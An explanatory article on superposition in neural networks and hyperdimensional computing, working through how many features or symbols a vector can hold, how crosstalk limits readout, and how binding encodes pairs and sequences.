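# How many concepts a neural network can superpose, and whether rare ones can escape detection

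## What does it mean for a network to store more concepts than it has dimensions?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one layer after another. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every position in the text. This list is the layer's *activation vector* at that position, and its length d is the number of *dimensions*. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical figure. The vector has to hold much of the information that later layers use, such as the text's language, its subject and the people it mentions.

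A text might touch on far more than 4,096 concepts, though any one sentence touches on only a few. *Superposition* relies on this to store more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Each concept gets its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and demonstrated it in very small trained networks. Mathematicians had already studied the underlying problem in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that covers when a long list of mostly zeros can be recovered from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as the same problem inside a network.

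### Features and their directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. We should be able to learn from its activation vector that the text discusses tennis, that it mentions each player, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. Features can also be more abstract. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

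Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as easily as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude useful ones that a network learns but humans have no name for. They tentatively settled on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

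Here, m is the number of features in a layer, k is the number active at once on a typical input, and p is the fraction of inputs on which a given feature is active. (Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions.) *Sparsity* means that k is small compared with m. If a layer had a million features and each was active on one input in 10,000, about 100 would be active on a typical input.

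The *linear representation hypothesis* says how features make up the activation vector h. Feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction wᵢ, which is itself a list of d numbers. The vector is the weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

When two features are present together, their vectors add, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treats these two properties as the core of the hypothesis. The network may need a complicated computation to decide whether a text is about tennis, but only the final step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear.

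The evidence that real networks represent features as linear directions is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Several language models place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which counts against the strong version. The weak version has plenty of support, but results depend heavily on the choice of feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts of "black or white" at each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while readouts of "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Superposition requires only that the weak version hold for the features under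 discussion.

### Why sparsity leaves room

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores m concepts and m is larger than d, some of their directions must overlap. Worse, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, infinitely many combinations of feature values add up to the same activation vector. Recovering the original values therefore requires some further constraint that rules out most of these combinations.

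Sparsity can let a network store more concepts than it has dimensions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows roughly why with a counting argument. If features and neurons are either on or off, twenty features that combine freely have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and need twenty neurons. If at most two features are ever on together, only 211 combinations remain, and eight neurons have enough states to give each its own. The combinations that never occur leave room for other features. This argument only counts states, so it does not guarantee that a later layer could recover the features with the operations available to it.

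### Signal and crosstalk

The simplest way to read a feature is to pick a readout direction vᵢ and take its dot product with the activation vector, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Substituting the sum for h splits the reading into two parts:

vᵢ · h = fᵢ(vᵢ · wᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(vᵢ · wⱼ), where the sum runs over every j other than i.

The term in fᵢ is the signal. The sum is the *interference*, or *crosstalk*, which is what the other active features add to the reading because their directions overlap with vᵢ. Suppose that vᵢ · wᵢ is 1 and every other overlap is 0.05. One other feature at full strength shifts the reading by only 0.05, which hardly matters, but a hundred shift it by 5, enough to hide a signal of 1. Inactive features add nothing, so the total number of features, m, affects the reading only by limiting how small the overlaps can be.

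A feature can be read out along a direction other than its own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. A readout perpendicular to the happy direction still recovers "cat" perfectly, and one perpendicular to the cat direction recovers "happy". This cannot work for every feature when there are more features than dimensions, because some combination of feature values, not all zero, then adds up to the zero vector, and every linear readout returns zero for it. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that many writers treat as one: that features enter the vector linearly, and that a linear readout can recover each one.

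Crosstalk can also help when concepts tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in passages of text. The networks gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of one word helped the network read the other correctly. Treating crosstalk as noise makes sense when features fire independently, but real concepts often do not.

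Prieto and colleagues also make "stored" precise with a definition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A decoder is any rule that turns h back into feature values. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

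### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network stores m = 2 features in d = 1 dimension, using the directions +1 and −1. Its activation is then a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Elhage and colleagues studied this code as one of the natural ways to fit two features into one dimension, and Shi and colleagues worked out how well two decoders recover the features from h.

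One decoder uses a *ReLU*, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). The other, the best possible linear decoder, estimates feature 1 as p + h/2 and feature 2 as p − h/2.

| Features on | Probability | h | ReLU decoder (f₁, f₂) | Best linear decoder (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
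| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |
| only 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½, p − ½ |
| only 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½, p + ½ |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | p, p |

The ReLU decoder errs only when both features fire and cancel out. That happens with probability p², and the error on each feature is then 1, so its mean squared error is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

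R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. The rarer the features, the closer the code comes to holding two things in one number.

The linear decoder has an R² of ½ whatever p is. Its slope is also ½, the covariance of f₁ with h, p(1 − p), divided by the variance of h, 2p(1 − p). The table shows that when feature 2 fires alone, the linear decoder predicts about −½ for feature 1 instead of 0. Making the features rarer makes this mistake less frequent, but it reduces the variance of f₁ in the same proportion. The ReLU decoder avoids the mistake by setting negative values to 0, but the linear decoder is better when p is above ⅓.

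The network could instead store feature 1 exactly and always output 0 for feature 2. That gives a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code with its ReLU, so sharing the dimension gives a smaller error whenever p is below ½.

A low linear score therefore does not show that a feature is absent. But the ceiling of ½ applies to predicting the feature's value. A yes-or-no readout can use a threshold, which is itself a small nonlinearity, and classify feature 1 as on whenever h exceeds ½. It then makes errors in exactly the same cases as the ReLU decoder.

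### Three features in a plane

Now let d = 2 and m = 3, with three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other. The dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving t, 0 and 0, so recovery is exact at any strength.

If all three features are equally active, the three arrows cancel and h is the zero vector. h is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart, as Shi and colleagues note. Elhage and colleagues saw trained toy networks learn this triangle, which makes sense for sparse features because all three being active together is the combination that occurs least often.

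In the case between these two, a reasonable decoder can output zero for a faint feature that is still recoverable from the vector. Suppose feature 1 has strength 1, feature 2 has strength 0.4 and feature 3 has strength 0. The readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU decoder outputs 0.8 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two, missing feature 2. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by ⅔ recovers the exact strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0. This works whenever at least one of the three features is off and none is negative.

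### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers often first met the problem through *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. A neuron here is one entry of the activation vector. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post on the distinction, mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, where short descriptions captured more than half of the neuron's variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would account for this, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

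Neurons can be polysemantic without any features being in superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions might each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no crosstalk, and rotating back restores the original code. Superposition depends on the overlap between feature directions, which rotation does not change.

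Such cases can arise naturally. The forum post describes a network with four neurons that learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. Its neurons respond to combinations of x and y, so they look muddled to anyone who varies one input at a time, even though the task has only two dimensions. The post's author still suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real networks. That may well be right, but Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

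### Probes, dictionaries and the two questions

The worked examples specify the feature directions from the start, but researchers have to estimate them in a trained network. They mostly use two tools to do this.

A *linear probe* is a single direction used to read one named feature. A researcher collects labelled inputs, say French and non-French texts, and fits the direction so that its dot product with the activation vector predicts the label. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) found that probes could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly even from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide.

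A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activation vectors by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, or *latent*, is a candidate feature that researchers try to interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Capacity is the number of features, m, that can share d dimensions when k of them are active at once. It depends on whether the network only has to store the features or must also read them linearly or compute with them. Most exact results are for idealised codes, often with random directions, and whether trained networks resemble those codes is an empirical question.

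These tools may miss rare features. Peng and colleagues prove, under an idealised form of the linear representation hypothesis, that as dictionaries grow, they recover features roughly from most to least common. Chris Olah suspected in Anthropic's 2024 updates that very rare features might even be the majority. A probe can target a rare feature directly, but only if someone has thought of it and found examples. A concept that matters for safety might fire faintly and on very few inputs, so we need to know how rare or faint a feature must be before both tools miss it.

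## How many items can be added into one vector before noise hides them?

Capacity is easiest to calculate when the directions are random. In *hyperdimensional computing*, also called vector symbolic architectures, every symbol gets its own long random vector, typically with thousands of entries. Programs constantly add these vectors together, so programmers need to know how many they can add before the individual symbols become unreadable. Because the vectors are random, elementary statistics gives a good answer.

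The *codebook* is the list of all m symbol vectors. In the simplest version, each vector xᵢ has d entries, and a coin flip sets each entry to +1 or −1. *Bundling* represents a set of k symbols by adding their vectors entry by entry:

h = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ.

This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with random directions and every feature either off or on at strength 1. The codebook corresponds to a layer's m features, and the bundled symbols to the k active ones.

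Random vectors work for this because they are almost perpendicular when d is large. The dot product of xᵢ with itself is exactly d. Its dot product with a different codebook vector is a sum of d random terms, each +1 or −1, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √d. For d = 10,000, the first dot product is 10,000 and the second is typically about 100 in size, so two different symbols overlap by about 1%.

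### Testing for one symbol

To find out whether symbol j is in the bundle, take the dot product xⱼ · h. There are two cases:

- If j is absent, the reading is a sum of k dot products between different random vectors. That amounts to dk coin flips, so the reading averages 0 with a standard deviation of √(dk).
- If j is present, one of the k terms is xⱼ · xⱼ, which is exactly d. The other k − 1 terms add noise with a standard deviation of √(d(k − 1)), which is practically the same as before.

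The two averages are d apart. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the separation is

s = d/√(dk) = √(d/k).

Crosstalk grows with the square root of k because the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. With random signs, the hundred overlaps of 0.05 that shifted a reading by 5 in the earlier example would typically shift it by only 0.5.

Suppose d = 10,000 and the codebook holds a million symbols. With k = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, so a stored symbol scores ten standard deviations above an absent one. A threshold halfway between them, at 5,000, is five standard deviations from each. Normally distributed noise goes that far in a given direction about three times in ten million, so testing the whole codebook gives about 0.3 false positives and almost never misses a stored symbol.

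With k = 400, the noise doubles and the separation falls to 5. The halfway threshold is then 2.5 standard deviations away, and about one absent symbol in 160 crosses it. The test finds all but two or three of the 400 stored symbols, but it also returns about 6,200 false positives. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would reduce the false positives to 0.3, but the test would then miss half of the stored symbols.

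The codebook's size matters much less than k. The chance that noise exceeds t standard deviations is at most ½e^(−t²/2). With the threshold at t = s/2, the expected number of false positives is therefore at most (m/2)e^(−d/8k), and keeping it below a small number ε takes at most

d = 8k ln(m/2ε)

dimensions. The number of items multiplies the whole expression, while the codebook's size appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a million symbols to a trillion, with k still at 100 and still 0.3 false positives, raises the required d from 10,000 to about 21,000. Bundling 200 items instead of 100 would cost nearly as much.

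In the optical hardware described in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), the number of bound pairs that could be retrieved with 99% accuracy also grew about linearly with the dimension d, as the theory for random codes predicts. Designers who want to compute with a bundle as well as read it tend to stay far below the limit. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) assumes that a 10,000-dimensional working memory can hold up to ten vectors at a time, partly by analogy with human short-term memory.

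### Picking the best match

A threshold is one way to read a bundle. Another is to compare it with the whole codebook and take the symbol with the highest reading. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked out how often this succeeds. In their task, a network stores a sequence of k symbols in one vector, with a fixed scrambling of the entries marking each position, and then has to name the symbol at a given position. The probability of naming it correctly is

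P(correct) = ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + s)]^(m−1) dz, with s = √(d/k).

Here φ is the normal bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The variable z is the noise in the correct symbol's reading. Φ(z + s) is the chance that one particular wrong symbol reads lower, and the power m − 1 appears because every wrong symbol has to read lower. When errors are rare, the formula reduces to

s² ≈ 4[ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)],

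where ε is now the error rate per symbol. If d = 10,000 and ε is 1%, a vector holds about 140 symbols from a codebook of a million, or about 350 from a codebook of 27 (the letters and a space). The approximation is somewhat pessimistic, so the true numbers are a little higher.

The formula doesn't depend on how the entries of the code vectors are distributed. The same curve matched simulations with ±1, normally distributed and complex entries. Adding noise with variance σ² to each entry at readout changes s to √(d/(k + σ²)), so for ±1 codes a noise variance of 50 lowers s as much as 50 more items would.

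Frady and colleagues also measured capacity in bits per neuron, dividing the information that the retrieved sequence carries about the true one by the number of neurons (d). The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for 27 symbols and slightly more than 0.5 for large codebooks. Tony Plate's earlier approximation had suggested about 0.11 for 27 symbols. The new maximum is much higher partly because it occurs where many symbols are retrieved incorrectly, and the older approximation was inaccurate there. Accurate storage holds fewer bits per neuron. For example, a list of 100 symbols from a codebook of a million contains about 2,000 bits, so at d = 10,000 it uses only 0.2 bits per neuron, with an error rate of less than one in 100,000.

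Half a bit is only about a third of the entropy in each entry when just two ±1 vectors are added, since each entry of the sum is −2, 0 or 2 and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. When the same researchers trained the encoding and decoding of a 1,000-neuron network by gradient descent, its recall improved until it matched the theory for random codes, but no further. Very long training made recall worse when many items were stored. This is decent evidence that random codes are hard to beat with this kind of readout, but the inputs were random symbols with no pattern to exploit. Prieto and colleagues' small networks did better than they would have by treating crosstalk as noise, because the words they encoded tended to occur together.

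A better decoder can recover more than half a bit per dimension, so that limit comes from the simple readout and not from the vector itself. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) combined methods from compressed sensing with interference cancellation, a communications technique that subtracts signals already decoded so that they don't interfere with the rest. This recovered 1.40 bits per dimension with smaller codebooks, up from a previous best of 1.20. With larger codebooks the rate more than doubled, from 0.60 to 1.26.

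A linear readout could not have achieved this. A later version of Frady and colleagues' theory, *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018), compares the simple dot-product readout with the best possible linear one. For a sequence of k inputs, each with m independent values, the best linear readout can remove the crosstalk only if km is no larger than about d. Beyond that, it does no better than the dot product. This condition means roughly that there can be no more unknown numbers than dimensions, but superposition by definition has more.

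### What different questions cost

The normal approximation behind these formulas becomes exact only as d grows. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) proves bounds that hold for finite d, for several questions about a bundle.

The analysis of summed codes starts from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections. A set can be written as a vector of m zeros and ones, whose squared Euclidean length is the number of symbols in the set. Bundling compresses this vector to d numbers, and the lemma guarantees that, with suitable scaling, its Euclidean length stays nearly the same. For a relative error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the required d is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the set or the codebook. Estimating how many symbols a bundle contains to within 10% therefore takes relatively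 few dimensions, even when the bundle contains far too many symbols to identify.

The dot product of two sets' bundles estimates how many symbols the sets share. If the sets have k₁ and k₂ members, the error is at most ε√(k₁k₂). The true count is a whole number, so rounding the estimate gives the exact count if the error is below ½. Guaranteeing this requires ε to be smaller than 1/(2√(k₁k₂)), so the dimension d has to grow with the product k₁k₂. A membership test is the special case where one set has a single member, so d only has to grow with the size k of the other set.

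The table gives sufficient dimensions, up to constant factors. The sparse codes in its last two rows are mostly zeros, with a few ones in random positions.

| Code | Question | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Summed ±1 | Which of the m symbols are in the set? | k log(m/δ) |
| Summed ±1 | How many symbols do two sets share? | k₁k₂ log(1/δ) |
| Sum rounded to ±1 | Which of the m symbols are in the set? | k log(m/δ) |
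| Sum rounded to ±1 | Do two sets share anything? | k₁k₂ log(1/δ) |
| Sparse, capped at 1 | Is one given symbol in the set? | k log(1/δ) |
| Sparse, summed | How many symbols do two sets share? | u₁u₂ log(1/δ), where u₁ and u₂ count the unshared members |

The difference between k and k₁k₂ is large in practice. With two bundles of 100 symbols at d = 10,000, each shared symbol adds 10,000 to their dot product, but the roughly 10,000 pairs of different symbols add noise with a standard deviation of 10,000. A single shared symbol therefore can't be distinguished from the noise, although each bundle on its own can be read almost perfectly. Restoring the separation to 10 would take a million dimensions. Anyone who has the codebook can avoid this by decoding both sets first and comparing the results, which takes two million dot products instead of a single one.

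These bounds are more useful for showing how d grows than for estimating its actual value. For a rounded bundle of 100 symbols from a codebook of a million, with a 1% chance of any error, the constants in the proof give d ≈ 107,000, while a normal approximation gives about 20,000.

### Rounding the sum

The entries of a summed bundle are whole numbers that get larger as items are added. Some architectures keep only the sign of each entry, so that a bundle has the same form as a single symbol. Each entry is then the majority value among the k symbols at that position, with ties broken at random.

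A stored symbol agrees with the majority only slightly more often than chance. Clarkson and colleagues show that the probability of agreement is about ½ + 1/√(2πk), because a symbol's vote matters only when the others are evenly split. For k = 100 that is 54%. The average reading is d√(2/(πk)) and the noise is about √d, which gives a separation of

s = √(2/π) · √(d/k) ≈ 0.8 √(d/k).

Rounding therefore reduces the separation by 20%, and making up for it takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many dimensions, but each entry needs only one bit.

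If a program adds vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition, the first vector agrees with the result on a fraction ½ + 1/2ʳ of entries after r vectors. With ten vectors that is 50.1%, compared with about 62% if the program adds all ten and rounds once. At d = 10,000, 50.1% is too close to 50% to distinguish from noise. The most recent vector still agrees on 75% of entries, so the result mainly reflects the last few vectors added.

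Frady and colleagues studied a gentler version, in which each entry stops growing at a maximum size. Older items also fade in this version, but slowly enough that the network can take in an endless stream and keep a readable record of the most recent items. The information retrieved per bit of storage was highest when each entry had about four to six bits.

### Sparse codes and Bloom filters

In Frady and colleagues' analysis, merely setting many of the ±1 entries to zero weakens the signal and the noise equally, so the separation stays at √(d/k) until very few nonzero entries are left.

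Sparse codes with only zeros and ones never have negative overlaps, so other symbols can't cancel out a stored one. Each symbol has r ones at random positions, and the vector for a set has a one wherever any of its members does. This is a *Bloom filter*, a data structure from 1970 for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A symbol passes the check if all r of its positions are on. Stored symbols always pass, but an absent symbol also passes if the stored ones happen to have switched on all of its positions, which has a probability of about (1 − e^(−rk/d))ʳ.

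The next table compares the three codes for d = 10,000 and a million symbols. It gives the expected number of false positives, with the number of missed symbols in brackets. The two ±1 codes use the halfway threshold. The Bloom filter has r = 17, which is about the best choice for 400 items because it leaves roughly half the positions on.

| Items bundled (k) | Summed ±1 | Rounded to ±1 | Bloom filter |
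|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 (0) | 33 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 400 | 6,200 (2.5) | 23,000 (9) | 6 (0) |
| 1,600 | 106,000 (169) | 159,000 (255) | 314,000 (0) |

At 400 items, the Bloom filter gives six false positives, compared with thousands for the summed code, and stores only one bit per entry. At 1,600 items, 93% of its positions are on, so almost a third of the codebook passes the test, and it performs worst of the three. Sparse codes of this kind fail suddenly instead of getting worse gradually as the ±1 codes do.

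A Bloom filter caps each entry at 1, unlike a plain sum of feature directions. But a decoder could cap the plain sum of the same sparse codes and get identical results. A network that stores features linearly could therefore have the same advantage at 400 items, as long as its decoder is nonlinear. The ReLU decoder for two features in one dimension beat the best linear decoder in a similar way.

### Eleven codes compared

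Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tested eleven published architectures on the same bundling task. For each one, they generated a codebook of 1,000 random vectors, bundled k of them (from 2 to 50), and retrieved the k codebook vectors most similar to the bundle. Accuracy was the share of retrieved vectors that were in the bundle. They varied the dimension from 4 to 1,156, repeated every combination ten times, and recorded the smallest dimension that reached 99% accuracy.

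| Code | Dimensions needed for 15 items |
|---|---|
| Sparse binary | 320 |
| Complex numbers of length 1 | 330 |
| Summed ±1 | 470 |
| Normally distributed, rescaled sum | 510 |
| Dense binary, majority vote | 750 |
| Rounded ±1 | 790 |

For every code, the required dimension grew roughly linearly with the number of items in the bundle. In a second test, with the bundle fixed at ten items, the required dimension grew only logarithmically with codebook size, and the ranking of the codes stayed the same.

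The number of extra dimensions needed for rounding matches the calculation well. Multiplying 470 by 1.57 gives about 740, and the two rounded codes needed 750 and 790. Those two are the same code written with different symbols (0 and 1, or −1 and +1), so the gap of 40 fairly indicates how much random variation remains after ten repetitions. Frady and colleagues' approximation for rare errors would give about 650 dimensions for the summed code, which is too many, as expected.

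The result for complex numbers is less impressive than it looks, because each complex entry has two coordinates. Frady and colleagues count each entry as two numbers, so 330 entries would become 660 numbers. Schlegel and colleagues warn that memory per dimension differs greatly between codes. The sparse binary codes still do well when memory is counted, since each entry is a single bit. They also showed the abrupt failure described above, with accuracy jumping from very low to almost perfect over a narrow range of dimensions. Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to the bundle filling up with ones. Removing some of them after bundling made the transition more gradual.

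The experimenters gave the decoder the number of items to return, so it never had to decide whether a weak match was real. In that respect, the task was easier than a membership test.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these numbers assume that the items are equally strong. If item i has strength aᵢ instead, the noise has a standard deviation of √(d(a₁² + … + aₖ²)), and the separation for item i is

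sᵢ = aᵢ √d / √(a₁² + … + aₖ²).

Suppose that 99 items have strength 1 and one has strength 0.1, with d = 10,000. The faint item's separation is 1, which makes it practically indistinguishable from an absent one, while the others have a separation of about 10. Raising the faint item's separation to 10 would take 100 times as many dimensions. In general, an item with a fraction a of the normal strength needs 1/a² times as many dimensions to be equally visible to a simple readout.

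A decoder that cancels interference could do much better. Once it has identified the 99 strong items, it can subtract them, which makes the faint one easy to detect. This requires accurate estimates of the strong items' strengths. If each estimate is randomly too high or too low by 0.1, the errors left after subtraction have a combined size of about 1, against a signal of 0.1. The faint item's separation is then still about 10, which is plenty for a codebook of a million. With errors of 0.5, the separation falls to about 2, and the decoder can't distinguish the faint item from false positives.

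It matters just as much that the code vectors are independent. Frady and colleagues' theory requires every entry of every vector to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so the overlaps between vectors have random signs and mostly cancel. In a trained network, features with similar meanings may well have similar directions, and related features also tend to be active together. If 20 active features each overlap by +0.05 with an absent one, they add 1 to its reading and make it look present, whereas random overlaps of the same size would typically add only 0.22. Clarkson and colleagues leave for future work the case where the vectors themselves carry meaning.

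Finally, every test here uses the codebook. The dependence on m is only logarithmic because the decoder already has each candidate's exact vector and just has to rule out the wrong ones. In a trained network, researchers first have to estimate those vectors from the activations.

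## What does binding add, and what does it cost?

A bundle records which symbols are present but not which ones belong together. If red, square, blue and circle each have a vector, then "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" both become

red + square + blue + circle,

and no decoder can tell the two scenes apart. Order disappears in the same way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a small network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. Adding the three number vectors gives the same sum as for 2, 7, 1, so the network couldn't do its task from that sum. *Binding* solves this by combining two vectors into a third that represents the pair.

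### Unbinding one pair by hand

The simplest kind of binding multiplies matching entries, written red ∘ square. With ±1 codes, the product is +1 where the two vectors agree and −1 where they differ. The first scene becomes

h = red ∘ square + blue ∘ circle.

Any ±1 vector multiplied by itself gives all ones, so multiplying h by red cancels the red in the first pair:

red ∘ h = square + red ∘ blue ∘ circle.

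The last term is noise that the other pair leaves behind. Here is the calculation with d = 8:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| red | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| square | +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| blue | −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |
| circle | +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 |
| red ∘ square | +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |
| blue ∘ circle | −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| h | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, −2 |
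| red ∘ h | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2, 2 |

The dot product of red ∘ h is 6 with square and −2 with each of the other three vectors. Without noise, the value for square would be 8, but the blue circle shifts it by −2. If the colours in the scene are swapped, the same steps give 6 for circle and −2 for square.

With k pairs, the noise consists of k − 1 such leftover products, so the separation is about √(d/k), just as for single symbols. In a 10,000-dimensional vector, 100 bound pairs are as readable as 100 single symbols.

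However, binding makes the individual members harder to find. The product is nearly perpendicular to each member, so comparing h with red gives −2 in the example, which doesn't show that anything is red. Someone who doesn't know red's partner could add up red ∘ x for all n possible partners x and use the total as a single readout direction, but the separation is then only √(d/(kn)). With d = 10,000, 100 pairs and 100 possible shapes, it falls from 10 to 1. Testing the 100 possible pairs one at a time keeps it at 10 but takes 100 directions. A linear probe would therefore easily miss a concept that occurs only inside products.

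### Permutation, convolution and tensor products

Multiplication ignores order, since red ∘ square equals square ∘ red. Moving the entries around avoids this. Let R shift every entry of a vector one place along. A shifted random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so "dog bites man" can become

dog + R bites + R² man.

Shifting the sum back by two places aligns "man" with its codebook vector and leaves the other words as noise. A shift R can also keep each object's properties together, because (red + square) + R(blue + circle) differs from (blue + square) + R(red + circle).

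Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations* bind with *circular convolution* instead. Entry j of the result is the sum of aᵢbⱼ₋ᵢ over all i, with the indices wrapping round from the end of the vector to the start. A similar sum, circular correlation, approximately reverses this. With Plate's normally distributed codes, a vector recovered from even a single pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with the original, and the added noise is about what one more pair would contribute. Schlegel and colleagues list a variant whose vector entries are complex numbers of length 1. Binding adds their angles and unbinding subtracts them, so a vector bound in a single pair is recovered exactly.

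The *tensor product*, which Paul Smolensky proposed for this purpose in 1990, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Usually one vector stands for a role, such as "subject", and the other for its filler, such as "dog". Unbinding is exact, even with several pairs in the sum, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. But the result grows with each vector bound. Two vectors of 100 entries give a table of 10,000, and binding a third gives a million entries. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the two-vector table, and circular convolution sums its wrapped diagonals. Both keep the result at d entries but introduce noise.

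### Capacity for pairs and sequences

Clarkson and colleagues prove that testing for one pair in a rounded bundle of k key–value pairs requires on the order of k log(m/δ) dimensions, the same as testing for a single symbol. Their proof assumes that each key appears in only one pair and that no symbol serves as both a key and a value.

The guarantee for estimating how many bound pairs a summed bundle contains is weaker than the one for single symbols. For single symbols, log(1/δ)/ε² dimensions are enough, up to a constant. For pairs, the guarantee needs log³(k/εδ)/ε², and for bindings of q symbols the power of the logarithm rises to q + 1, with a further factor that grows with q. More dimensions are needed because bound vectors aren't independent of each other. For example, multiplying red ∘ square by square ∘ blue gives red ∘ blue, so the first two products determine the third.

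Suppose a bundle contains every combination of many colours with many shapes. It equals the sum of the colours multiplied by the sum of the shapes, so each entry is the product of two roughly normal numbers and takes extreme values more often than an entry in a sum of independent symbols. Estimating the number of pairs to a given accuracy therefore takes about 4 times as many dimensions as it would for such a sum. That factor rises to about 13 for combinations of three properties and about 40 for combinations of four.

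For a rounded sequence of L sets containing k items in total, Clarkson and colleagues' bound for testing whether a symbol is at a given position is Lk log(Lm/δ). The extra factor of L may well come from the proof, which splits the entries into groups to handle the dependence between shifted copies of a vector. Frady and colleagues' formula for sequences lacks this factor and matched their simulations. In an unrounded sequence, estimating the total number of items takes K² log(K/εδ)/ε² dimensions, where K is the most times any one symbol appears. Repetition requires more dimensions because the repeated symbol's shifted copies share the same random entries.

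### Why deeper structures need more dimensions

Binding produces another vector of length d, so a program can bind a whole structure into a larger one. In "Ann thinks that Bob saw the dog", the vector for the inner sentence can fill a role in the outer one. The result expands into a sum with one term per word, in which the word is bound to the chain of roles that leads to it. Each term adds noise when a program reads any of the others.

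With three roles at each level, each added level of depth triples both the number of terms and the required d. At d = 10,000, the separation is 11 with four levels (81 terms), 6.4 with five (243 terms) and 3.7 with six (729 terms).

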